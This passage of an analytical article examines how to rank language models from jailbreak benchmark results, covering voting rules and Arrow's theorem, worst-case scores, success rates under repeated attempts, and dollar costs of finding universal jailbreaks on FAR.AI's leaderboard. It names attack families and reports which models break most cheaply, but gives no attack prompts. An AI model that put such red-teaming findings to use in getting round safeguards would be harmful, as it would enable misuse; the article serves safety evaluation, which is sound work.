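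The other two rules don't help much. Among these three models alone, the Borda count gives a three-way tie, with each model's places summing to 6, and three different rankings tie under Kemeny's rule. In the full list of ten, the Borda count puts GPT-oss-20B ahead with a sum of 10, against 11 for each of the other two, but only because of where the remaining seven models fall.

This cycle is weak evidence of a real conflict, because Grok 4.1's win over GPT-5 depends on two very small gaps. The cycle disappears if an attack counts as a vote only when its gap passes the usual 95% test, with the same assumptions as before about the number of goals. GPT-5 then beats both GPT-oss-20B and Grok 4.1, which tie with each other.

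Nobody appears to have published a count of cycles among jailbreak attacks. The 20 models in Deniz and colleagues' table make 1,140 groups of three, and apart from inconsistencies caused by ties, only the group above forms a cycle. If the three attacks ranked the models at random, about 63 groups, or one in 18, would form cycles. The attacks agree well enough to make cycles rare among these models, but cycles may not be rare in a benchmark with more attacks of more varied types.

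### Arrow's theorem

Suppose there are at least three models and a finite number of attacks, at least two. Each attack ranks all the models, possibly with ties, and a rule combines these rankings into a single result. The next table lists Arrow's five conditions, following the version for benchmarks in *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026). Each rule in the last column fails only the condition in its own row.

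| Condition | What it requires | A rule that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every possible combination of rankings | Pairwise majority, used only where the votes are consistent |
| Social ordering | The result is a full ranking, possibly with ties | Pairwise majority, used on every table |
| Weak Pareto | If every attack puts A above B, so does the result | Alphabetical order |
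| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The result's order of A and B depends only on how each attack orders A and B | Borda count |
| Non-dictatorship | No single attack always decides which of two models ranks higher | Ranking by PAIR alone |

By Arrow's theorem, no rule satisfies all five conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* notes an exception for the simplest cases. With only two models, for example, pairwise majority meets every condition, because a cycle needs at least three models.

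In Arrow's version of independence, the list of models stays fixed but their results can change. The Borda count fails this version too. If Gemini 3 and Grok 3 stayed on the list but scored below Claude-3.5 on Cipher, Claude-3.5 would overtake Grok 4, even though the order of Claude-3.5 and Grok 4 relative to each other would be the same as before on every attack. Kemeny's rule must also fail independence, because it meets the other four conditions once it has a way to break ties.

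### Why the theorem holds

The usual proof shows that any rule meeting the first four conditions must have a dictator. A group of attacks "carries" model A over model B if the rule ranks A above B whenever every attack in the group ranks A above B and every other attack ranks B above A. Weak Pareto implies that the group of all attacks carries any model over any other.

We first show that a group with this power over one pair of models has it over every pair. Suppose a group carries A over B. Suppose also that every attack in the group ranks A above B and B above a third model, C, while every other attack ranks B above both A and C. The result ranks A above B because the group carries A over B, and it ranks B above C because every attack does. Since the result is a consistent ranking, it must also rank A above C.

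This argument holds however the other attacks order A and C. By independence, the position of B can't affect the overall order of A and C. The group therefore determines that order by itself. Similar arguments show that it also determines the order of every other pair.

The second step shrinks the group. Suppose the group has more than one attack, and split it into two parts. Let the first part rank the models A, B, C, the second part B, C, A, and any attacks outside the group C, A, B, as in the cycle above. Every attack in the group puts B above C, so the result does too.

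Compare A with C. If the result puts A above C, the first part has got its way against all the other attacks, which put C above A. If it doesn't, C is at least level with A, so B must be above A. That is the second part's ranking, and all the other attacks put A above B. Either way, a smaller group has put one model above another against all the other attacks, and by the first step it has the same power over every pair. Repeating the split eventually leaves one attack, which is the dictator.

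### One attack, one vote

A dictator is unacceptable in an election because every voter has an equal claim to be heard, but this reason doesn't apply to attacks. A buyer who expects only adaptive attackers could reasonably rank models by PAIR alone, and that ranking would meet Arrow's other four conditions. The drawback is that it puts Claude-3.5 third, even though that model failed on 28% of the encoded requests.

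There is no obvious case for giving every attack one vote, because a near-copy of an attack gives it a second vote, just as it gives it extra weight in an average. If a tester added a copy of Cipher to the nine-model table, seven pairs of models that had a majority winner would tie. With two copies, Cipher would have three of the five votes, and the majority order would be Cipher's order. One remedy, from Rofin and colleagues, is to vote first within each group of similar tests and then between the groups.

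Voting limits how much a developer can gain by training on a single known attack. If training on PAIR raised a model's PAIR score to 100 and changed nothing else, GPT-5, Grok 4.1 or Grok 4 could overtake Claude-4.5 in average score. None of them could overtake it under pairwise majority or the Borda count, because Claude-4.5 would still be first on the other two attacks.

Majority voting is easier to exploit with a weak model than the Borda count is. If a developer trained Grok 3 until it came first on PAIR and Jailbroken, Grok 3 would beat every other model by at least two votes to one, however badly it did on Cipher. The Borda count would still rank Claude-4.5 first.

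*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* measured this on a much larger scale. It calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first overall, assuming that training on a task put the model first on that task and changed no other result. On a benchmark with 24 reasoning tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under mean win rate, 13 under the arithmetic mean and 12 under pairwise majority. The order of the rules might differ on a jailbreak benchmark with only a few attacks. Still, these results are a good argument for the Borda count where developers are likely to train on the test.

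### Tables that avoid cycles

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings, but some combinations may never occur in jailbreak results. *Beyond Arrow* examines three conditions under which pairwise majority always gives a consistent order.

The best known is single-peakedness. It holds if the models can be arranged along a line so that each attack ranks one model first and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority votes are then consistent if the number of voters is odd. With single-peaked rankings, no attack ranks the middle one of any three models on the line below the other two. In Condorcet's pattern each model comes last once, so the pattern is not single-peaked, as Morreau (2025) also points out in *Notes to Arrow’s Theorem*.

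Attacks can disagree and still meet this condition. Suppose more capable models always resisted persuasion attacks better and encoding attacks worse, and nothing else mattered. Persuasion attacks would then rank the models from most to least capable, and encoding attacks would rank them in the reverse order. The majority ranking would be consistent, but its order would depend only on which kind of attack the benchmark had more of. So a consistent majority does not prove that the ranking measures one underlying trait, or that it would hold for a different selection of attacks.

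The second condition, group separability, requires that any set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that every attack's ranking places all of one group above all of the other. Which group ranks higher may vary between attacks. Under the third condition, the rankings from any two attacks may differ in the order of at most one pair of models.

The nine-model table meets none of the three conditions. GPT-5, Grok 4.1 and Claude-3.5 each come last of the three under a different attack, so the results are not single-peaked. Among the models ranked below Claude-4.5, Cipher mixes any two groups that PAIR and Jailbroken both keep apart. Any two attacks also disagree on the order of at least four pairs of models. The majority order is still consistent, which is possible because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. When the conditions fail, Gordienko and colleagues recommend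 checking the majority votes directly.

They tested how often cycles arise on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, using results from Stanford's HELM project for 23 models. Their voters were measures of performance, such as accuracy, running time and length of output, rather than attacks. They found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. In formal logic, for instance, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4.

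That result is less damaging than it sounds, because a subject counted if any three models formed a cycle under any three of six measures, which gave each subject about 30,000 chances to count. In a broader test with selected sets of models and measures, majority votes were consistent in 93.7% of cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings of the same sizes. They were always consistent with three measures of accuracy, but in 80.8% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

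Jailbreak attacks probably fall between these cases. They all test resistance to harmful requests, so they should conflict less than accuracy and speed do, but they are much less alike than four ways of marking the same answer. The same study gives a baseline for the nine-model table. If three voters rank nine models at random, their majority votes are consistent only 14.2% of the time.

### Changes to the list of models

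Under the Borda count, whether Grok 4 ranks above Claude-3.5 depends on whether Grok 3 is on the list, even though a buyer choosing between the two has little reason to care if it is. Without Grok 3, the two models would tie with sums of 12, and adding it puts Grok 4 ahead. A developer could exploit this by entering extra models that beat a rival on the attack where that rival is weakest.

A tester can read the size of the gap between two models from their scores, without relying on which other models are in the test. The other models do provide useful information, because the number of them between two scores is a rough guide to the size of the gap. For example, Grok 4's lead of 28 points over Claude-3.5 on Cipher spans five places, while Claude-3.5's lead of 18 points on PAIR spans two.

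Rofin and colleagues measured how often such changes occur by starting with two random systems, adding others one at a time, and counting how often an addition changed the order of the systems already ranked. Across 50 runs, the order under the Borda count changed an average of 8.0 times per run on GLUE and 5.4 on SuperGLUE. Under the Copeland rule, which ranks systems by their majority wins minus their losses, the averages were 2.8 and 0.9. Under the arithmetic mean, the order never changed.

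Gordienko and colleagues took the 15 most accurate models in each subject of the HELM results and ranked them by their average place on accuracy, time and length. Adding one more model changed the order of at least two of the original 15 in 44 of the 57 subjects. In one case, adding Llama-2 dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, below two models it had beaten. Llama-2 was less accurate than all of them, but faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Again, these voters were measures of accuracy and efficiency, which conflict more than most attacks do.

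Zhang and Hardt studied seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks and found that those with more diversity, meaning their tests ranked models more differently, were also more sensitive, meaning irrelevant changes had a larger effect on the final ranking. This is a problem for jailbreak testing, because the variety that helps a benchmark expose different weaknesses also makes its ranking less stable.

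The trade-off is a pattern observed in existing benchmarks, not a consequence of Arrow's theorem. The Borda count illustrates why it arises in ordinal benchmarks. If every attack ranks the models in the same order, adding a model can't reverse any pair. A reversal requires attacks that disagree about the pair, so that the lower-ranked model can gain more points from the addition than the higher-ranked one.

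### Less than a full ranking

Arrow's theorem also requires a full ranking, which many users don't need. The theorem doesn't apply to dominance, which can leave pairs of models unranked. Dominance works on every table, respects unanimous results and compares two models using only their own results. Any single attack can prevent a pair from being ranked, though none can rank a pair by itself.

That veto is hard to avoid. The philosopher Allan Gibbard considered rules that may treat undecided pairs as ties and must be consistent only in their strict comparisons. He proved that any such rule that meets Arrow's other conditions has a fixed group of voters who decide any question on which they agree, and each of whom can block the others. Under dominance, that group includes every attack.

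A buyer who wants one model needs only a winner. Claude-4.5 beats every other model in the ten-model list, so the cycle below it doesn't affect that choice. Gordienko and colleagues found winners more often than complete orders when they compared seven classifiers on 80 data sets, using accuracy and two measures of running time as voters. Majority votes gave a complete order on 40 data sets and a classifier that beat all the others on 61.

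Winners were also more stable than full rankings. In the MMLU subjects with a consistent majority order, the team repeatedly drew new samples of the questions and recalculated accuracy, time and length. The winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of samples, and the full ranking stayed the same in 75.6%.

If there is no winner, Gordienko and colleagues recommend a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. The same idea works further down a ranking. A publisher of the ten-model list could put Claude-4.5 first, then GPT-5, GPT-oss-20B and Grok 4.1 together, then the other six models in order. This shows the cycle without ranking the three models within it.

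### The size of the gaps

Robustness scores contain more information than ranks, and all these voting rules discard the extra information. A rule under which two gaps of 0.3 points outweigh one of 37 seems to ignore the most important fact about GPT-5 and Grok 4.1. Averages take the size of each gap into account, and they meet Arrow's other conditions: they work on every table, give a full ranking, respect unanimity, compare any two models without regard to the others, and have no dictator. Arrow's theorem does not rule them out because it covers only rules that use rankings alone.

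The economist Amartya Sen examined this escape in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). Sen replaced each voter's ranking with a numerical scale, an approach that *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) describes as aggregating cardinal utility functions. Sen showed that numbers alone do not help. Suppose the final ranking must stay the same if someone changes the scale of each attack separately:

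r′(i, j) = a_j + b_j × r(i, j), with b_j greater than zero.

Arrow's impossibility then returns, because the right choice of a_j and b_j can turn any two unequal scores on an attack into any other two scores in the same order. For example, dividing the PAIR scores by 100 and multiplying the Cipher scores by 100 would change GPT-5's lead from 37 points to 0.37 and Grok 4.1's lead from 0.32 points to 32. If a rule must be unaffected by such changes and compares two models using only their scores, it can depend only on their order on each attack. A tester could fix the scale from the spread of all the models' scores, but this would violate independence.

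Magnitudes therefore help only if they are comparable across attacks. *Interpersonal Comparability and Social Choice Theory* (Roberts, 1980) shows which rules each kind of comparability allows. If a one-point gap means the same on every attack, a rule can add gaps together, as an average does. If a score of 70 also means the same on every attack, a rule can compare models by their lowest scores.

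Attack success rates are easier to combine than people's preferences, because a tester who knows how often attackers use each attack can combine the rates into an expected rate of harmful answers. But the rates also depend on choices that differ between attacks, such as the number of attempts allowed. If attempts succeeded independently, with the same chance on every goal, doubling the attempts would turn a robustness score of r into r² ÷ 100. On PAIR, this would lower Claude-3.5's score from 41 to 16.8 and Gemini 3's from 20 to 4. Claude-3.5's average is now 0.2 points higher than Gemini 3's, but after the change it would be 2.5 points lower. The order of the models on PAIR would stay the same, so the result of any voting rule would not change.

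Ranks are therefore the safer choice when a tester can't justify a common scale. But the exact scale hardly matters when comparing GPT-5 and Grok 4.1, because GPT-5 has the higher average under almost any weights. This makes the majority vote that ranks GPT-5 below Grok 4.1 hard to defend.

### Kemeny's rule as an estimate

Voting can also be a way to discover a fact rather than to combine preferences. Condorcet treated voters as judging which of two options is truly better, with each voter right more often than not. In *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988), Peyton Young used this idea to justify Kemeny's rule statistically. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) also describes the rule as a maximum-likelihood method, which means that, under certain assumptions about noise, it picks the ranking that makes the observed results most probable.

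Suppose there is one true order of robustness, and each attack independently puts each pair of models in the right order with the same probability p, which is above one half. If a proposed true order has D disagreements with the attacks out of N comparisons, the probability of the observed results is proportional to

p^(N − D) × (1 − p)^D.

Each extra disagreement multiplies this probability by (1 − p) ÷ p, which is less than one. Kemeny's order is therefore the most probable, because it has the fewest disagreements. Independent errors could make a single attack's comparisons inconsistent, but excluding those cases changes the probability by the same factor for every proposed order.

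In the nine-model table, Kemeny's order has 11 disagreements out of 108, so the best estimate of p is 97 ÷ 108, or 0.90. The results are then about 8.8 times as probable if Grok 4.1 is truly more robust than GPT-5 as if the reverse is true. They are nearly 700 times as probable under Kemeny's order as under the order of the average scores, which has three more disagreements. This confidence is unwarranted because the calculation treats a lead of 0.28 points as equally reliable as a lead of 37.

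The results that Xu and colleagues tabulated for 13 attacks also conflict with a single value of p. If attacks made independent errors, two of them would agree on the order of a pair of models with probability p² + (1 − p)². On average, two of the ten attacks without ties agreed on 80% of the pairs that matched one of the three strongest models with one of the other seven, which implies that p is 0.89. They agreed on only 54% of the pairs among those seven, which implies that p is 0.64. A majority vote of nine independent attacks would almost always order a pair correctly if p were 0.89, but only about 81% of the time if p were 0.64. About four of the 21 pairs among the seven models would then be in the wrong order.

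Real attacks are not independent either. Several encoding attacks may all fail because a model can't read encoded text, so their votes together provide little more evidence than one. And if encodings favour weaker models while persuasion favours stronger ones, encodings may rank some pairs of models wrongly more often than correctly. Most importantly, Young's argument assumes that a true order exists. If robustness consists of several separate traits, Kemeny's rule still returns a ranking, but there is no true order for it to estimate.

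Even when a true order exists, the best rule depends on how noisy the attacks are and on whether the tester wants to find the best model or rank them all. Young showed that when p, the probability that an attack orders two models correctly, is only slightly above one half, the model with the highest Borda count is the most likely to be the best, although Kemeny's rule still gives the most probable full ranking.

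## Ranking by the strongest attack or by the cost of an attack

The argument for ranking models by their worst result is that someone who wants a harmful answer can ignore the attacks that a model resists and use the one that works. Averages and votes instead let every attack influence the ranking, including those an attacker would ignore.

### The lowest score

The worst-case score of model i is its lowest robustness score against any attack in the test:

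W(i) = min r(i, j), taken over all attacks j.

This rule doesn't require weighting the attacks, and adding an exact copy of an attack doesn't change the ranking. A model also can't make up for a serious weakness to one attack by doing well against others.

All nine models in the aiXamine table do worst against PAIR, an attack that adaptively rewrites prompts, so ranking them by their worst result gives the same order as ranking them by PAIR alone. Claude-3.5 is third in this ranking but fifth by mean score, because the mean includes its poor result against encodings.

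Third place is uncertain because Claude-3.5's 3-point lead over Grok 4.1 is well within sampling error. Averaging in the other attacks could dilute such an error, but this ranking uses the results of only one attack.

Noise also raises the highest measured success rate when a test includes more attacks. Suppose 20 attacks each have a true success rate of 40% against one model, and the tester tries each on 100 goals. If the errors are independent, the highest measured rate will be about 49% on average. A second model has one attack with a true success rate of 45% and 19 much weaker ones. Its highest measured rate will be about 45%, so it will usually look more robust than the first model, even though its strongest attack has a higher true success rate.

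An attacker can also use different attacks on different goals. The share of goals that at least one attack breaks is at least the highest success rate and at most the sum of the rates. For Grok 4.1 the rates are 62.00%, 0.90% and 2.88%. If they applied to the same goals, an attacker who tried all three attacks would succeed on between 62% and 66% of them. For Claude-3.5 the rates are 59.00%, 0.93% and 28.45%, so the range is 59% to 88%. Claude-3.5 is more robust than Grok 4.1 when each is scored by its strongest attack, but it could be much less robust against an attacker who tries all three.

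A more basic problem is that nobody knows the true worst case. A new attack can lower a model's lowest score but never raise it, so the published score is only an upper limit on worst-case robustness. If an attack broke every model on every goal, all of them would score zero and could not be ranked this way.

That possibility is realistic for attackers with enough time. Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that every frontier system the UK AI Security Institute tested remained vulnerable. But the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. A worst-case score that ignored effort would not show this improvement.

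### More attempts at each goal

The simplest measure of effort is the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

Allowing more attempts per goal can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A has a 2% chance of failing on each attempt at every goal, while model B always fails on 10% of goals and never fails on the rest.

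| Attempts per goal | Model A, goals broken (%) | Model B, goals broken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 5 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 6 | 11.4 | 10 |
| 10 | 18.3 | 10 |
| 100 | 86.7 | 10 |

Model A looks safer with up to five attempts but much less safe with 100. If each attempt on goal g has a chance p_g of success, the expected success rate after K attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p_g)^K over the goals. With one attempt, this is the average of p_g. As K grows, it approaches the share of goals on which the attack has any chance of success. A single-attempt success rate isn't enough to predict how quickly a model's success rate will rise with more attempts, because it doesn't show how the risk is spread over goals.

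Judge errors accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly counts 2% of safe responses as harmful, a perfectly safe model would get the same results as model A in the table. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* therefore recommends validating the whole procedure for choosing among many responses, not just the judge's accuracy on single ones.

Real attempts are often not independent. Near-copies of a prompt tend to fail together, and an adaptive attack may become more effective with each reply. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a curve of success against the number of attempts depends on the attack and the judge as well as the model. It also recommends choosing the attempt budgets before testing, because a tester could otherwise pick the budget that favours a particular result.

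### Do the curves of real models cross?

Few commercial models have published results at several attack budgets. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents and found that only Anthropic published success rates for prompt injection at more than one budget. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives one such set of results, from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the success rate would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The much lower observed rate at 100 attempts suggests that some cases were far harder to break than others.

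Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured success after up to 1,000 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench goals. The table gives the percentage of goals on which each of three attacks succeeded against two models, as scored by two judges.

| Attack | Judge | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
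| Random text changes | HarmBench classifier | 92.62 | 97.55 |
| Random text changes | Language model | 88.59 | 87.99 |
| Trained suffix generator | HarmBench classifier | 75.16 | 100.00 |
| Trained suffix generator | Language model | 72.18 | 99.31 |
| Trained rewriter | HarmBench classifier | 99.97 | 98.66 |
| Trained rewriter | Language model | 98.43 | 92.71 |

Each model is more robust in three of the six rows, so a budget of 1,000 attempts doesn't settle which ranks higher. The suffix generator learned its method on an earlier Llama model, which probably explains its near-perfect results on Llama. With random text changes, the two judges rank the models differently, but under one judge the gap between the models is less than one goal.

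The team also showed that the ranking of two attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random text changes were less effective than the suffix generator with one attempt but more effective with 15.

Testing 1,000 attempts per goal is expensive, so Feng and colleagues also developed a way to predict the result from fewer. They assume that the chances p_g follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. After many attempts N, the share of goals still unbroken is then approximately

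C × N^(−a),

where C and a depend on the attack, the model and the judge. With a = 0.4, ten times as many attempts would cut the unbroken share by about 60%. Using 100 attempts per goal, their best method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points. A simpler method, which treated each goal's observed success rate as its true chance, had an average error of 12.04 points. It predicts that a goal unbroken after 100 attempts will never break.

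Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes this formula and argues that the exponent a changes as the number of attempts increases. In Biroli's account, each goal has a barrier E, and a single attempt succeeds with probability about e^(−E). The barriers roughly follow a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation differ between models. These are 2.75 and 1.89 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 3.03 and 0.69 for Gemma 2 9B.

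With these values, Biroli's approximate formula gives success rates of about 17% of goals on Llama and 6% on Gemma after one attempt, but about 86% and 96% after 100 attempts. Gemma's rate overtakes Llama's after roughly 20 attempts because Llama has more very easy goals and more very hard ones. However, Biroli adjusted the attack's strength separately for each model to keep single-attempt rates low, so the example shows that the spread of risk differs between real models, but not which of these two is more robust.

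A direct comparison comes from Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*. They attacked Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with additional safety training, using up to ten attempts on each of 200 HarmBench goals. These are the success rates after ten attempts:

| Attack | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-4B-SafeRL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based search | 36 | 67 |
| PAIR | 98 | 75 |
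| Templates and encodings | 86 | 83 |

Under PAIR, the original model was more robust at low effort but the SafeRL version was more robust at higher effort, so the curves of two real models crossed under the same attack. The SafeRL version also has the better worst case after ten attempts (83% against 98%), although gradient-based search breaks it almost twice as often as the original. Small open-weight models may not be typical, and the judge in this study was a small language model. Still, the result shows that a ranking at one budget may not hold at another.

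### Measuring cost

Counting attempts ignores how much computation each one takes. Sending a fixed template takes one response from the target, while a gradient-based search may run the target more than a hundred times to choose its next prompt. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore propose measuring effort in computing operations. Their approach follows traditional computer security, where a system's "work factor" is the amount of computation needed to break it.

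Running a model with N parameters on L tokens (pieces of words) takes roughly 2 × N × L operations. The team adds up the operations for the target, any attacking model and the judge, and reports the average computation per goal at which an attack has broken half the goals. This lets testers compare attacks with very different methods. A cautious tester could rank each model by the successful attack that needs the least computation.

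Such a ranking depends on what counts as breaking a model. In the earlier example, model A fails 2% of the time on every goal, and model B always fails on 10% of goals. If breaking a model means succeeding on 5% of goals, B takes one attempt per goal and A takes three. If it means succeeding on 50%, A takes 35 attempts and B never breaks.

The computation an attack needs also depends on the model's size, not just the strength of its safeguards. For Qwen2.5, templates needed 2.8 times as much computation to succeed on half the goals against the 7-billion-parameter version as against the half-billion-parameter version. But the larger model takes about 14 times as many operations to produce a response of the same length, so it could appear more robust just because each response takes more computation. After ten attempts, the success rates were 94% and 99%.

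The team's absolute figures need particular caution. Several of the reported totals are below 10 trillion operations even though they include the judge, and a single call to the judge should take about 29 trillion by the team's own formula.

### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI measures cost in dollars. For the first edition of its AI Security Leaderboard, in July 2026, Timm and colleagues counted universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of goals in at least one of five areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). An attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak on many requests, so it is more valuable than a single success.

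The team used 72 goals in each area. Half asked for specific technical information, and half were more general but openly harmful. The team assembled 1,000 attacks at random from their collection of building blocks, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500.

The team tested the attacks in stages because running every attack on all 360 goals would have cost too much. They first tried each attack on eight goals per area. Attacks that succeeded on at least half the goals in an area moved on to 24 new goals there, and those that again succeeded on at least half moved on to the area's full set of 72. An attack with a true success rate of 75% would pass the first stage about 97% of the time, so this screening probably removed few universal jailbreaks.

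| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The difference between Grok and Gemini under random search is too large to be chance. The 95% intervals are roughly 50 to 80 jailbreaks for Grok and 11 to 28 for Gemini. Expert guidance raised the share of attacks that were universal from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. Grok's share was still higher, but it was 1.7 times Gemini's instead of 3.5 times. Choosing Gemini over Grok therefore makes a smaller proportional difference against a skilled attacker.

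The random and expert searches also found similar weak points. Their success rates across the ten combinations of these two models and five areas had a Spearman correlation of 0.93. This is good evidence that expertise made existing weaknesses easier to exploit, but weaker evidence that other types of attack would give the same ranking, because both searches used the same building blocks.

A single total can hide differences between areas. Under random search, Grok 4.5 had more universal jailbreaks overall than Grok 4.3, but it had none in biology, where Grok 4.3 had ten. Grok 4.5 could therefore be the better choice for someone mainly concerned about biological weapons.

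The judge may also have affected the counts. In a check against human labels, it missed 23.6% of real successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If these rates applied to every attack, an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach a measured rate of 75% on average. In biology, the judge missed a third of real successes, and at that error rate an attack that always succeeded would have a measured rate of only 67% on average.

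Random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology for any of the four models. The judge may have missed some successes, but that is probably not the whole explanation. The providers' systems blocked more than 80% of unaltered biology requests before the models produced any text, and the same judge accepted the ten biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. The judge's error rates also come from a sample partly balanced between apparent successes and failures, so they may not hold for the most effective attacks.

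### How the prices work

The average cost in the table is the amount spent testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The figures imply that FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on random search for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first. Their imagined attacker tries attacks in random order, tests each on eight goals, and runs the promising ones on enough further goals to bring the total to 103. That is enough to tell a success rate of 75% from one of 85% with reasonable confidence. The expected cost is

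cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V ÷ W) × R.

Here c is the average price of one attempt, s is the share of attacks that pass the first check, V is the number of attacks in the pool, and W is the number expected to pass both checks. R corrects for near-copies, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten different ideas.

For example, suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, 10% of attacks pass the first check, and 20 of 1,000 are expected to pass both. The attacker has to try about 50 attacks at an average of 17.5 attempts each, which is 875 attempts, or $87.50. If near-copies double the number of attempts, the cost is $175.

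The dollar amounts depend heavily on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, calls cyber Grok 4.5's weakest area and gives a cost of $24 there, apparently by dividing spending by jailbreaks found. The formula instead gives $206 for cyber, and $954 for an attacker who skips the first check. By the formula, Grok's weakest area is chemistry, at $102, and cyber is the most expensive of the four areas where the search succeeded.

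The order of the models is more stable than the costs. Grok cost less to break than Gemini in all four areas, with or without the first check. The order also stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the threshold for a universal jailbreak from 60% to 90% and changed several other settings.

### When the search finds nothing

If no attack works, W is zero and the formula would require dividing by zero. The team reports a lower bound instead. Suppose a share q of all possible attacks are universal jailbreaks. The chance that n random attacks include none of them is

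(1 − q)^n.

If about 0.3% of possible attacks were universal, a random sample of 1,000 would have a 5% chance of containing none. If none are found, we can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below about 0.3%. An attacker choosing at random would then need to try more than 330 attacks on average to find a universal one. The reported lower bound on the cost of doing so is $14,200.

This is a bound on the average cost of random search. A lucky attacker could find a jailbreak on the first attempt, and a better method could cost much less. Even if only 0.3% of the more than 100 million possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, there would be more than 300,000 of them.

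The bound also depends on how much testing FAR.AI did. If it had tried 10,000 random attacks and found nothing, the bound would be about ten times higher, although the model would be no more robust. The identical bounds for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore don't show which of the two is more robust.

Excluding adaptive attacks matters most for these two models. Timm and colleagues left them out because searching against each live model would have been too expensive, but they note that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 on some individual goals.

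### Whose costs?

Measuring cost seems to solve the problem of combining unlike attacks. Success rates from template attacks and conversational attacks may not be comparable, but their costs can be compared in dollars. FAR.AI's estimates provide a reasonable common unit for an attacker who buys access through an API and already has the necessary software.

Other attackers have different costs. The estimates don't include the labour of building the software or the skill needed to design the expert attacks. For someone working by hand, the hours that Davies reports may be a better measure. A well-funded group might not care whether a jailbreak costs $58 or $278, but a cost of several million dollars could stop it. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, other attackers can use it for almost nothing until the developer blocks it.

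Prices also change for reasons unrelated to safeguards. The cost given by FAR.AI's formula is proportional to the price of an attempt, so if a developer halved its API prices, the estimated cost of breaking its model would also halve. Testers can compare safeguards by holding the price per attempt constant, but they should use actual prices to estimate what an attacker would pay, which may produce a different ranking.

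The cost of attacking a model can also depend on other models. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attack prompts on a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and then sent them to Qwen3-8B. The prompts succeeded on 15% of goals after ten steps. More effort on the small model brought little further gain, and the success rate never reached 50%. Even so, developing prompts on a small model can lower the cost of attacking a larger one.

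### Attackers who switch models

An attacker who fails against one model can try another. If any of several models would serve the attacker's purpose, the relevant cost is the lowest among them. Among the four models FAR.AI tested, the lowest cost was $58, for Grok 4.5. Making Claude Fable 5 harder to break would not change that figure, and raising Grok's cost to $1,000 would increase it only to $278, the cost of breaking Gemini. FAR.AI argues in its launch statement that the security of the ecosystem depends greatly on the weakest models attackers can reach.

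This argument assumes that the weakest model is capable enough to help an attacker. A model that gives poor advice on weapons may add little danger even if it never refuses. Timm and colleagues measured whether answers were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or how much they would help. Some attackers will also give up after a few refusals or attract attention while trying several models, so strong safeguards on popular models can still reduce misuse.

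The leaderboard may omit the weakest available model. FAR.AI tested only models that companies host themselves, and Davies found that models with open weights were 15 times easier to compromise. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, to write many of their test goals.

For a company choosing a model for its own chatbot, the effort needed to break the easiest model on the market matters less, because an attacker who wants that particular chatbot to produce harmful text can't switch to another model. The company needs to know how much effort it takes to break the model it plans to use, with the filters it will have in place.
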